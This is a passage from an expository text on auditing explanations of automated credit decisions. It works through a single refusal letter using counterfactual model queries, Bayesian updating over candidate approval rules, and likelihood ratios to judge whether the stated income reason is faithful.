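Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^*$ is the model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers measure the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Oh and Jin point out that neither comparison uses information about the phenomenon's causes or mechanisms. Even perfect scores on both therefore cannot show that the phenomenon works as the explanation suggests.

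For a lender, $f$ is whether people repay. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment well and does refuse people because their income is below 30,000. It might still be wrong to conclude that low income causes missed payments. Unstable employment could cause both. A temporary rise in income above 30,000 would then change the model's decision without making the applicant more likely to repay.

Oh and Jin accept that, for prediction, a lender needs accuracy and not an account of causes. They urge caution when someone uses the explanation to make a claim about people, such as when a bank defends a refusal by saying that low incomes lead to default. The bank would have to support that claim with repayment records and studies of what happens when incomes change. Its own records would be incomplete, since they contain no repayments from the people it refused.

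Oh and Jin still see a role for explanations in science. Together with existing theory and other evidence, a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, which researchers can then test. This supports the practical view, but an auditor should distinguish hypotheses about the model, which can be tested by running it again, from hypotheses about borrowers, which can only be tested with evidence about them.

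### Auditing one credit refusal

In the earlier example, the applicant in postcode A has an income of 20,000, and the letter gives an income below 30,000 as the reason for the decision. The lender's file contains the same four decisions as before, two refusals in postcode A and two approvals in postcode B.

The auditor should first record everything that might later change, including the exact wording of the letter, the date, all the data the lender used, the version of the model, and whether staff could override it. If the lender used an explanation method, the auditor also needs its settings and the date the lender chose them. Writing down the starting odds and the planned tests before testing begins keeps the results from influencing those choices.

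The letter could support several claims, and the auditor should decide which to test. The applicant may care most about whether a higher income would have secured the loan, while a regulator may care more about whether the postcode made a difference.

If the auditor can run the model, the first query should be the original application. If the model now approves it, the auditor may have a different version from the one that made the decision, in which case further queries would not help assess the letter. If the model declines it again, two more queries can distinguish between four simple rules that all fit the lender's file. Both queries keep everything else in the application the same.

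| Possible rule for approval | Starting probability | Income 31,000, postcode A | Income 20,000, postcode B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 30,000 | 50% | approved | declined |
| Postcode B | 20% | declined | approved |
| Both | 15% | declined | declined |
| Either | 10% | approved | approved |
| Some other rule | 5% | unknown | unknown |

The starting probabilities are invented. The last row covers rules the auditor has not thought of, on the assumption that each of the four possible pairs of results is equally likely under them.

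Suppose the model approves the application with the higher income. The income rule's probability rises from 50% to 80%. If the model then declines the application from postcode B, it rises to

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+0.05\times0.25}\approx98\%$$

Together, the two results have a likelihood ratio of 40, which is far stronger evidence than any reader's impression of the letter could provide. They do not confirm the threshold or rule out an effect of age or any other feature that stayed the same.

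If the model declines both applications, the lender may require a high income as well as postcode B. The letter would then be incomplete, and an applicant who found a better-paid job would be refused again. If the model approves both, either a higher income or a move to postcode B would have helped, but the letter mentions only one of them.

An auditor who has only letters from real applicants is in a much weaker position. One approval in postcode B for an otherwise identical applicant would contradict the letter, but failing to find one may mean very little. Suppose the auditor examines 20 independent matched pairs without finding a contradiction, and that a faithful letter would never produce one. If each pair had a 4.25% chance of exposing an unfaithful letter, the higher of the two rates from the study of German bank customers, the likelihood ratio is

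$$\frac{1}{(1-0.0425)^{20}}\approx2.4$$

and even odds rise to about 70%. At the lower rate, 0.27%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so 20 clean pairs are worth no more than the fact that the letter looks right. Other kinds of claim can require far more cases, as the sample-size bounds for testing local explanations show.

The applicant can sometimes get a better explanation by asking the lender to be more specific. Since the CJEU suggests explaining how different data would have changed the result, an applicant in the EU could ask what the decision would have been with an income of 31,000, or with the same income in postcode B. The answers would still need verifying, but they would be definite enough that later letters could contradict them.

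The auditor should report the reason as unverified if nobody could run the model, if nothing links the model the auditor ran to the actual decision, or if the available tests would probably have given the same results for an unfaithful explanation. An unverified reason may still be true, and the audit should also state which alternatives remain. An accurate finding would be that the four decisions on file fit the lender's stated reason and a postcode rule equally well.

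An auditor may need to reach different conclusions about different claims in the same letter. After the two successful queries, the auditor could report good evidence that income decided this application and that the postcode alone would not have changed the result. If the lender also says its model never uses postcodes, that claim would remain unverified, because model 3 would give the same answers even though it uses the postcode to look up its threshold.
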